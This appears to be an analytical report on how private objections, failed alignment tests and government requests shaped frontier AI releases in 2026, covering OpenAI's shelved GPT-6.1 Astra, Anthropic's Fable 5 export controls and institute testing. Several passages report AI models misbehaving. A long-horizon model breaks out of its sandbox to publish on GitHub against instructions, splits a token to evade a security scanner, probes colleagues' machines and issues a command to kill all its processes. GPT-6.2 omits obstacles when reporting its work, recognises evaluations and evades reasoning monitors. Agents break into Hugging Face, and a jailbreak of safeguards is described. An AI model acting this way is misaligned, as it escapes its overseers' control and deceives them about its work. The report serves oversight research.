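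It is unclear whether an objection, a failed test or a decision by the leaders led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's summary refers to concerns "raised by researchers during internal testing", which could mean either that researchers objected or that they reported test results as part of their job. Jain told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, but did not mention a rule that made the decision automatic. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," which suggests that there was room for judgment.

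The best-supported reading is that bad test results led OpenAI's leaders to cancel the release. Jain explained the decision but was not quoted as saying who made it. There is no evidence in these accounts that anyone in the company wanted to release the model and had to be talked out of it. If researchers argued for cancelling it, this is the largest private success in this report, because OpenAI gave up a whole release. On the published evidence, it is a probable case at best.

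Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too but sets an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. That leaves open whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Public alarm and the decision on GPT-6.1

Nobody is known to have campaigned against GPT-6.1 Astra, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known about its faults. In that narrow sense, the case counts as a change made without a public campaign. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by lab employees, was about the speed of the whole industry rather than this model.

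But OpenAI was already under heavy pressure over the same kind of fault that GPT-6.1 had. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. Rai reported that the company was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and had said it might find more incidents. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had said a week before the cancellation that it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also endorsed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for slower development. Releasing an agent that was worse at staying within its limits would have been very hard to defend in those weeks, whatever OpenAI's researchers thought of it.

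Alarm alone doesn't seem to explain the decision, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the Hugging Face attack, despite placing the model at the highest level of cyber risk. The company could say that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol had, but it could not say the same of GPT-6.1 compared with GPT-6. Bad test results therefore probably made a difference. However, the pressure on OpenAI had also grown in the intervening weeks, and two cases are too few to separate the causes.

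OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back. Customers who give an agent access to their files and accounts need to know what it did there.

### What OpenAI released instead

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.1 would have come out in October, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update. That is a real setback when, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put it, OpenAI and Anthropic are in a heated battle for business customers, but it is far smaller than the word "scrapped" suggests. OpenAI had also paused training its most capable systems in the meantime, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

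GPT-6.2 still seems to have one of the two problems that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz. The card has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI evidently considers the fault important enough to name.

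This makes it harder to say what standard GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI cannot have a rule against releasing any model that reports its work less honestly than the last one, because it released GPT-6.2. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse at reporting its work honestly, or its failure to stay within scope may have been the deciding factor. OpenAI might also have relaxed its standard after seven weeks without a new model. Test scores for GPT-6.1 would help decide between these explanations, but Jain's public statements don't include any.

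According to the card, GPT-6.2 showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading as this continues, and thinks similar scores on harder problems mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The possibility that GPT-6.2 met OpenAI's standard because it recognised the tests weakens any release rule that relies on test scores, though nobody has shown that this happened.

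### The long-horizon model OpenAI paused

OpenAI had stopped another model earlier in 2026, with much less publicity. This general-purpose model was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős. A limited number of OpenAI's staff were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, disclosed that the company had suspended their access and later restored some of it.

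The post gives two examples of what went wrong. In one, OpenAI was evaluating the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to cut it off from the outside, then got through and published its entry.

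OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model. The leak was harmless because it concerned a training trick for a toy model, but it shows why closing a leak may achieve little once others have read the material.

The other example looks more deliberate. The model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions from the grading server. A scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

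OpenAI made four kinds of change before restoring access:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, after finding that its models got worse at this as a task went on.
- It built a monitor that looks at the whole course of a task and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

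OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though it gives no figures, and that everything they missed was of low severity. Some of the misses don't sound entirely trivial. In one, the model explored other live machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, and only a timeout prevented this. OpenAI knows the machines and may well be right about the severity, but no outsider is known to have checked.

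This case is clearer evidence of what a lab will do without public pressure than the GPT-6.1 case. OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had begun restoring access several weeks earlier, so the pause came before the Hugging Face attack. Contestants had seen the model's entry on GitHub, but they treated it as a useful idea and copied it. The changes are also much better documented than anything OpenAI did between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

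The OpenAI case is also weaker in other ways. The post says only that "we" observed the behaviour and "we" paused access, not who noticed it, whether that person had to argue for a pause, or whether anyone opposed one. OpenAI suspended a tool used by some of its own staff, which is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a product. Its existing evaluations had missed the behaviour, so no test failed before the model went into use. The evidence supports the conclusion that OpenAI paused access in response to incidents, and perhaps to an objection that nobody has described.

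OpenAI presented the episode as support for iterative deployment, its practice of releasing a model to a few people first and learning from what happens. Ordinary use did reveal faults that tests had missed, but the practice depends on someone watching. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened. OpenAI later said that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack, which implies that the agents were running without them. The better monitoring that resulted from the long-horizon pause evidently did not cover everything OpenAI was running in July.

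### A threshold that slowed GPT-6 Astra

The delay of GPT-6 Astra, a few weeks before GPT-6.1 was cancelled, is the closest case to a test result triggering a rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had expanded its safety testing and paused non-compliant work because its internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The "critical" level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so in this case the rule existed before the test result.

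Even in this case, the rule only partly explained the delay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company had then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The training pause lasted two weeks, during which OpenAI added monitoring and further isolated its test environments. Astra had played no part in the attack.

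The delay does not count as a private success. The Hugging Face attack was already public, as were the other incidents listed in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), including similar escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's own staff produced the evaluation, but no report describes an employee using it to argue against managers. The delay does show that a written threshold can slow a lab down. Such a threshold also gives testers something firmer to cite than the GPT-4o testers had.

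### Decisions by leaders to wait

In other cases, the public evidence includes no failed test or objection. OpenAI planned to release gpt-oss in the early summer of 2025, moved the date to July, and then postponed it indefinitely. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman as writing that the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". OpenAI released the model within a month. A colleague or an outside reviewer may have asked for the extra time, but Altman credited nobody. He was describing tests still to be run, so a test result had not stopped the release.

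OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to indefinitely halt "adult mode", a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT, is harder to classify. OpenAI said there was little hard data on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society, and that it wanted to do long-term research on the question, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). The article relays a Financial Times report based partly on unnamed sources.

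That is a safety reason of the kind an expert adviser or a worried employee might have given. But the company cited a gap in research and did not credit anyone with pointing it out. Newser also calls the project a "side quest", which suggests that OpenAI may simply have wanted to concentrate on its main products. Altman had announced the plan in October 2025 and it drew public criticism at once, so even if a private objection were documented, the public criticism could also explain the decision. The evidence indicates that OpenAI's leaders made the decision but does not establish why.

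Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is the oldest example and is now mainly of historical interest. The company had a working version in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It worried that an early release would speed up the race to build more powerful systems. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and what the public could already use had narrowed. No test had shown that Claude itself was too dangerous to sell, and there is no well-known account of an employee persuading reluctant leaders to wait. The founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they may have needed little persuading.

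Anthropic probably lost a lot by waiting, because ChatGPT then became the best-known AI product. But Anthropic was a small company with few customers then, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would do now that it has a large business and a stock-market listing to protect.

### Why these accounts are hard to check

Evidence about internal decisions is weaker than evidence about vulnerability reports because an employee who objects to a release works for the same company as the people who receive the objection. Jain's confirmation of the Journal's report on GPT-6.1 is valuable because it puts a responsible official on the record, but Jain speaks for OpenAI. No independent party has confirmed the test results, and an employee who remembers the decision differently may be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

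The test scores, the release standard as it stood before the tests, and a record of who argued for what would settle the matter. Labs seldom publish these documents, and outsiders mostly see them through leaks or court cases. Without them, reporters depend on unnamed sources, who may know only part of the story or may want to make their side of an internal dispute look better. Several outlets repeating a story adds little evidence if they all draw on the same report. Much of the coverage of GPT-6.1 goes back to the Journal. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relies instead on a New York Times account, which gives the same broad reason, that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards.

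Companies can also gain from appearing careful. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when OpenAI announced its pause in August 2026, and Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The pause let OpenAI look more responsible than Anthropic. By November, OpenAI had put off its listing until the following year but was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Safety is also a more flattering reason for holding back a model than poor quality or a need to use the computers for something else.

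This suspicion shouldn't be taken too far. A lab that pauses a release can lose customers and time, and Axios presented OpenAI's pause in its headline as a sign of weakness. Admitting that a new model misled its users more than the old one did is also poor advertising. OpenAI could have moved GPT-6.1's release date without giving a reason, and few people would have noticed.

The larger distortion is probably in which objections outsiders hear about. A lab can publicise a release it stopped, but it has little reason to mention an objection it overruled unless something goes wrong afterwards. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about GPT-4o only after users had forced it to withdraw the update. If the same testers had been uneasy about a model that customers liked, OpenAI would probably have overruled them in the same way, and nobody outside would know.

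## Private requests from governments, and what happens when they are refused

A government can punish a lab that refuses its request, while employees and outside testers can only try to persuade its leaders. In June 2026, the Trump administration privately pressed Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic kept them on sale, and the administration imposed export controls on both models the same day. About two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. No public campaign preceded either request.

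The value of these cases as evidence depends on why each lab gave way. Officials may have persuaded the lab, which could have refused without penalty but changed its plans because it accepted their argument. They may have made a request under implied threat, where the lab was formally free to refuse but had reason to expect punishment if it did. Or they may have compelled the lab with a legal order.

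### The executive order of 2 June

A week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for cooperating with labs on models with advanced hacking skills. Labs could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. Some people involved had wanted the framework to be mandatory. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks got it made voluntary, and another official pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licensing.

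That clause protects labs less than it seems to. It says that nothing "in this section" authorises compulsory licensing, so it does not limit the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) noted that the order does not specify what might happen to a lab that doesn't take part. Because the agencies had until August to design the framework, officials had no agreed procedure in June.

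### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had received explicit approval.

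That week, researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials that had been scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

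On 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to act, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

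The order did not formally stop Anthropic from serving American customers, but the government seems to have wanted a complete withdrawal. A US official told Axios that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that evening that the models would have to go offline, he called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

### Conflicting accounts of 12 June

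Sacks gave the government's version publicly, writing that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also relays a Politico report that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

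A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

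The accounts are partly compatible, since more than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, enough time for a short deadline followed by long arguments. But an official told Axios that the hours of talks happened early on Friday, while Anthropic's side says it had no earlier warning that the government saw a threat to national security. Officials may have called in the morning without putting it that strongly. Nobody has published a record of the calls that would settle the matter.

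The complaint about missing details is also only partly right. By that evening, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and a report that it correctly believed was the basis for the order, so it knew which flaw was at issue, even if officials had not explained why they thought it so dangerous. But Anthropic could hardly have chosen a fix over a withdrawal within the 90-minute deadline, because the eventual fix required a newly trained classifier.

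Both sides agree that Anthropic argued the flaw was minor and kept selling the models until the order arrived. The private request failed. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Officials may have had other worries that they didn't share with Anthropic. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the government suspected that a group linked to China had got into Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the flaw. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If these reports are right, the government could have restricted the model even if Amodei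 had won the argument about Amazon's finding.

### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon would have told Anthropic before the government. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's call to Bessent. They give no date or source for this, and Kahn (2026), writing for the same magazine three days earlier, said it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

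Amazon probably told Anthropic first, but the evidence is thin. Even if it did, Anthropic had at most two days to respond, because Fable 5 had been on sale only since 9 June. The case is therefore a poor test of whether a private report from Amazon alone would have led to a fix.

It is also unclear whether Amazon acted entirely on its own initiative. Politico quoted an unnamed source saying the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon was partly serving as a government tester, and officials would have expected it to report what it found. Jassy had raised a concern about every leading lab, though the government acted against only one, and he may not have expected his warning to cause a shutdown.

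### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks were deadlocked by 16 June, but the government later let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

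Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may reveal some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already fixed everything, and that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. In its own account, Anthropic doesn't mention a rejected version. It says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. If the official is right, the government's testers improved the fix, as they had in 2025, but this time Anthropic could not sell its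 best model until officials were satisfied.

Anthropic also made promises about future models. When a model advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, the company will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and set aside computing power for government research. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Lutnick wrote to the company that it had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to collaborate on future releases. These promises may matter more than the classifier, because they give officials a chance to object before customers get a model.

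### Whether the flaw mattered

Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models could match Fable 5's results. One of them, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so an American export order would not cover it. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had bypassed only its precautionary blocks and had not unlocked any of the skills that set Mythos apart.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had obtained help that people defending software need every day. She also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

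Anthropic chose her, which is reason for some caution, but other specialists agreed. According to Kahn, about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter urging the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were catching up.

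Her prediction was half right. By its own measurements, Anthropic blocked the technique almost completely, but the extra false alarms are the sort of damage to defensive work she had expected.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. The officials' argument has some merit, because matching a few results with weaker models shows that those results were harmless, but not what a skilled attacker could get from a stronger model with the same bypass or a variant of it. To show that the bypass was dangerous, the government would have had to demonstrate an attack that only Fable 5 could provide. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but nobody has published the results. On the public evidence, Anthropic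 and Moussouris have the stronger argument about Amazon's report, though not necessarily about the risk of selling a Mythos-class model.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI spent about a month showing GPT-5.6 to the government before the launch, starting before Anthropic shut off its models. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, then asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. A source said that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, and that officials had stepped in because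 its abilities were "Mythos-like".

OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the government had approved each one. OpenAI wrote more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent names and officials gave feedback.

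OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. Altman told employees in a memo that he had made the same objection to the government. The company said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, did not reach the critical level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack.

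CAISI tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company its approval, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In his memo, Altman had hoped for a gap of a couple of weeks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* does not mention any fault CAISI found or any change OpenAI made because of the testing. Officials had asked for the limit before this round of tests, so the results did not cause the delay.

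A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. That is a correct reading of the executive order, but it is harder to reconcile with what officials said in June, when one told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

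### Whether either case counts as a private success

One argument for counting the Fable 5 case is that it meets every condition. Amazon and then the government privately raised a concern, Anthropic withdrew two models and later strengthened a safeguard, and Anthropic itself links those changes to the concern. The experts' open letter doesn't disqualify the case, because it came after the shutdown and pushed in the opposite direction.

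But the withdrawal and the new classifier are evidence of what an export order can do, since Anthropic had already heard the private argument and rejected it. Amazon's finding would probably get the lowest rating on the severity scale that Anthropic proposed afterwards, so Anthropic would have had little reason to annoy programmers with more false alarms if its best model had not been offline. Fable 5 is a case of compulsion and should not be counted among the fixes that labs made when they were free to refuse.

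Anthropic might have won a legal challenge. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because the powers Lutnick used were never designed for publicly available AI models that people use over the internet. But a lawsuit would have taken time, so even a legally doubtful order could push the company to comply. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models.

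The GPT-5.6 release is more plausibly a case of a private request changing what a lab did. After officials asked it to, OpenAI narrowed and delayed the release, and it said publicly that it did so at their request. No published account describes an official threatening the company. OpenAI had been cooperating before the Fable 5 shutdown and already thought it might need to stagger the release. It also gave its own safety reason for staggering it, which was that tests cannot capture every way people might use such a capable model.

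Even so, Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the shutdown had told Axios. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests that it expected a refusal to delay wider release further. It had not foreseen that the government would approve customers individually, or that only about 20 customers would have access at first. OpenAI would probably have limited access somewhat anyway, but the implied threat best explains why it accepted such strict terms. The case counts as a private success in that no campaign was needed, but it is weak evidence that officials persuaded OpenAI of anything.

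A smaller request from a few weeks earlier may come closer to persuasion. Anthropic had been giving selected organisations access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to the Washington Post, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many overseas, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Press accounts suggested that it was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic says the lab did so quickly.

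In this case, Anthropic revoked a customer's access to a model after a private request, as an unnamed source close to the company confirmed to Axios. The source said there was no threat, but the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter. Cutting off one customer was also a small concession. Anthropic agreed to it quickly but refused, a few weeks later, to withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

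Compulsion could also make labs less willing to talk to governments in private. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research group, warned that the order might discourage labs from being open with officials about their models. Anthropic had told the government about Fable 5 before releasing it and had let officials test the safeguards, but it still lost the model three days after launch. It responded by promising officials more access, though with a stock-market listing ahead, it may not have felt free to promise less.

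## How private successes become known, and what stays hidden

Outsiders know a good deal about Anthropic's dispute with the White House because both sides briefed reporters. Most private engagement ends without a dispute, and the public hears of it only if someone involved chooses to talk or a court forces them to.

### Who tells the public

The public usually learns about private successes from the labs. When a lab describes a repair on its website or in a system card, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their joint accounts of September 2025, it picks the date and the wording, and it gains a reputation for listening to criticism. The lab will tend to leave out flaws it hasn't fixed, advice it rejected, and how long its customers were at risk. It may also leave out the tester, since it can describe a stronger filter without explaining who broke the old one.

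An evaluator can publish criticism that the lab would have cut, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But evaluators benefit from looking influential, and they often don't know whether the lab had already planned the change they recommended. Many of their reports also describe what a model can do, not what the lab did next. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) relays many of the institute's caveats, including that the models' safeguards were off, but mentions no change by OpenAI, and a test like this may not give the lab anything specific to fix.

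Security researchers control their own write-ups once an embargo ends. Some, like Radware with ShadowLeak, publish a dated timeline. Because researchers publish partly for publicity, they have little reason to write up a dull flaw. They also can't see inside the company, so their accounts rarely explain who pushed for the repair or what it cost.

A leaked story comes out when the source chooses, in the reporter's words. Sources often want their side to win an argument, as the unnamed people who gave rival versions of the Fable 5 talks presumably did, and their accounts usually come without documents. Conflicts are also more likely to leak, because nobody has much reason to call a reporter when an engineer raises a concern, managers agree and the team fixes the model.

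Court records are different because the company doesn't control which documents come out or when. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for a child-safety lawsuit and filed in court. Some of Meta's safety staff had objected to building chatbots for romantic and sexual companionship, and had worried about minors using them. Meta released the chatbots anyway, in early 2024. The state argued that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had driven the decision to reject the staff's advice. Meta accused the state of picking its evidence selectively, and the filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg.

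Private engagement failed in that case, at least at first. Lawsuits will mostly uncover failures, because people sue over harm and their lawyers look for warnings that a company ignored rather than warnings it acted on in time.

The last route is a participant's later account, such as Nathan Labenz's story of testing GPT-4. Participants can wait until they feel safe to speak, but by then they may have forgotten details or come to overestimate their own part. Many never speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released most former staff from the promise. For years before that, anyone who left after losing an argument about safety could have forfeited a lot of money by describing it.

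### What keeps the rest private

Confidentiality terms are the most obvious barrier to disclosure. OpenAI's rules for its GPT-5 biology bounty put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under NDA.

Less is known about the terms that bind government testers. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements as supporting "information-sharing, driving voluntary product improvements" and testing in classified environments. CAISI did not say whether it may disclose an improvement that the lab has not made public.

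The institutes' dependence on labs for access to the next model is a less visible barrier to publishing findings. There is no public evidence that CAISI or UK AISI has withheld a finding for this reason. But an institute could protect its access by leaving publication to the lab, which is largely what both did in September 2025. CAISI is also in a weak position because nobody in the federal government or at the labs has any legal duty to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

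Labs also get much of the benefit of outside testing without reporting any results. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld (*Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, 2026) that taking part "signals responsibility and cooperation with government". A lab sends that signal when it signs the agreement. If it later rebuilds a safeguard because of a test, announcing this adds a little credit but also reveals that the old safeguard was bad.

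Security concerns justify some of the silence. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and a detailed account of what such a model did could help an attacker. But complete secrecy isn't necessary. UK AISI published how long GPT-6.2 Astra typically took to break into the institute's simulated network (15.4 hours) and what a typical run cost ($168). The National Cyber Security Centre used the findings to urge British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. An institute could describe a lab's response at the same level of detail.

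Labs are reluctant to admit flaws partly because they fear lawsuits and embarrassment, but a lab may also honestly think it has nothing to announce. If a tester finds a fault in a model snapshot and the lab fixes it before release, customers never encounter it. Private engagement should work best during early testing, so many successes may have gone unrecorded for this reason.

### Counting the tests and their known effects

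The two institutes have published enough for a rough count. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models in the two years to December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The table compares these totals with the number of collaborations that had led to a publicly described change at a lab by the same dates.

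| Institute | Work it says it had done | Collaborations with a publicly described effect |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | More than 40 evaluations, to May 2026 | 2 (ChatGPT Agent; Anthropic's classifiers) |
| UK AISI | More than 30 models, to December 2025 | 2 (OpenAI's biological safeguards; Anthropic's classifiers) |

That is less than 5% for CAISI and less than 7% for UK AISI. Both figures are higher if one counts models instead of collaborations. UK AISI's two collaborations concerned at least four models (ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1), or about 13% of its total, and CAISI's two concerned at least three, or less than 8%. System cards may also describe other changes that nobody has collected.

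The table omits two cases that came after the institutes gave their totals. OpenAI updated its safeguards after UK AISI broke the ones on GPT-5.5. CAISI reportedly pushed Anthropic to improve its fix for Fable 5, though the government had already forced the model offline.

The two totals can't be added because one counts evaluations and the other counts models, and a single model can go through several evaluations. The institutes also share some work. In late 2024, before they took their present names, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

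The public has little idea which model was involved in most of these tests, let alone what the lab did in response. UK AISI lists its posts with a title and, usually, a one-sentence summary. In these listings, up to the Trends Report in December 2025, it names only five models from the big labs as subjects of its evaluations: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The Trends Report gave results in aggregate. Labs identify some of the other tested models in their system cards.

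Writers keep citing the same few examples. In May 2026, for example, SecureWorld cited two repairs to Anthropic's safeguards as evidence that CAISI's tests had practical results. These appear to be repairs that Anthropic had described eight months earlier.

### What the gap can mean

Most of the evaluations have no publicly described effect, and there are several possible reasons.

Some of CAISI's assessments probably found nothing for a developer to change. A test of how well a model can hack, for example, may produce a score without revealing a defect. CAISI's total may also include some of its assessments of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, and it has no known working relationship with the developers of those models.

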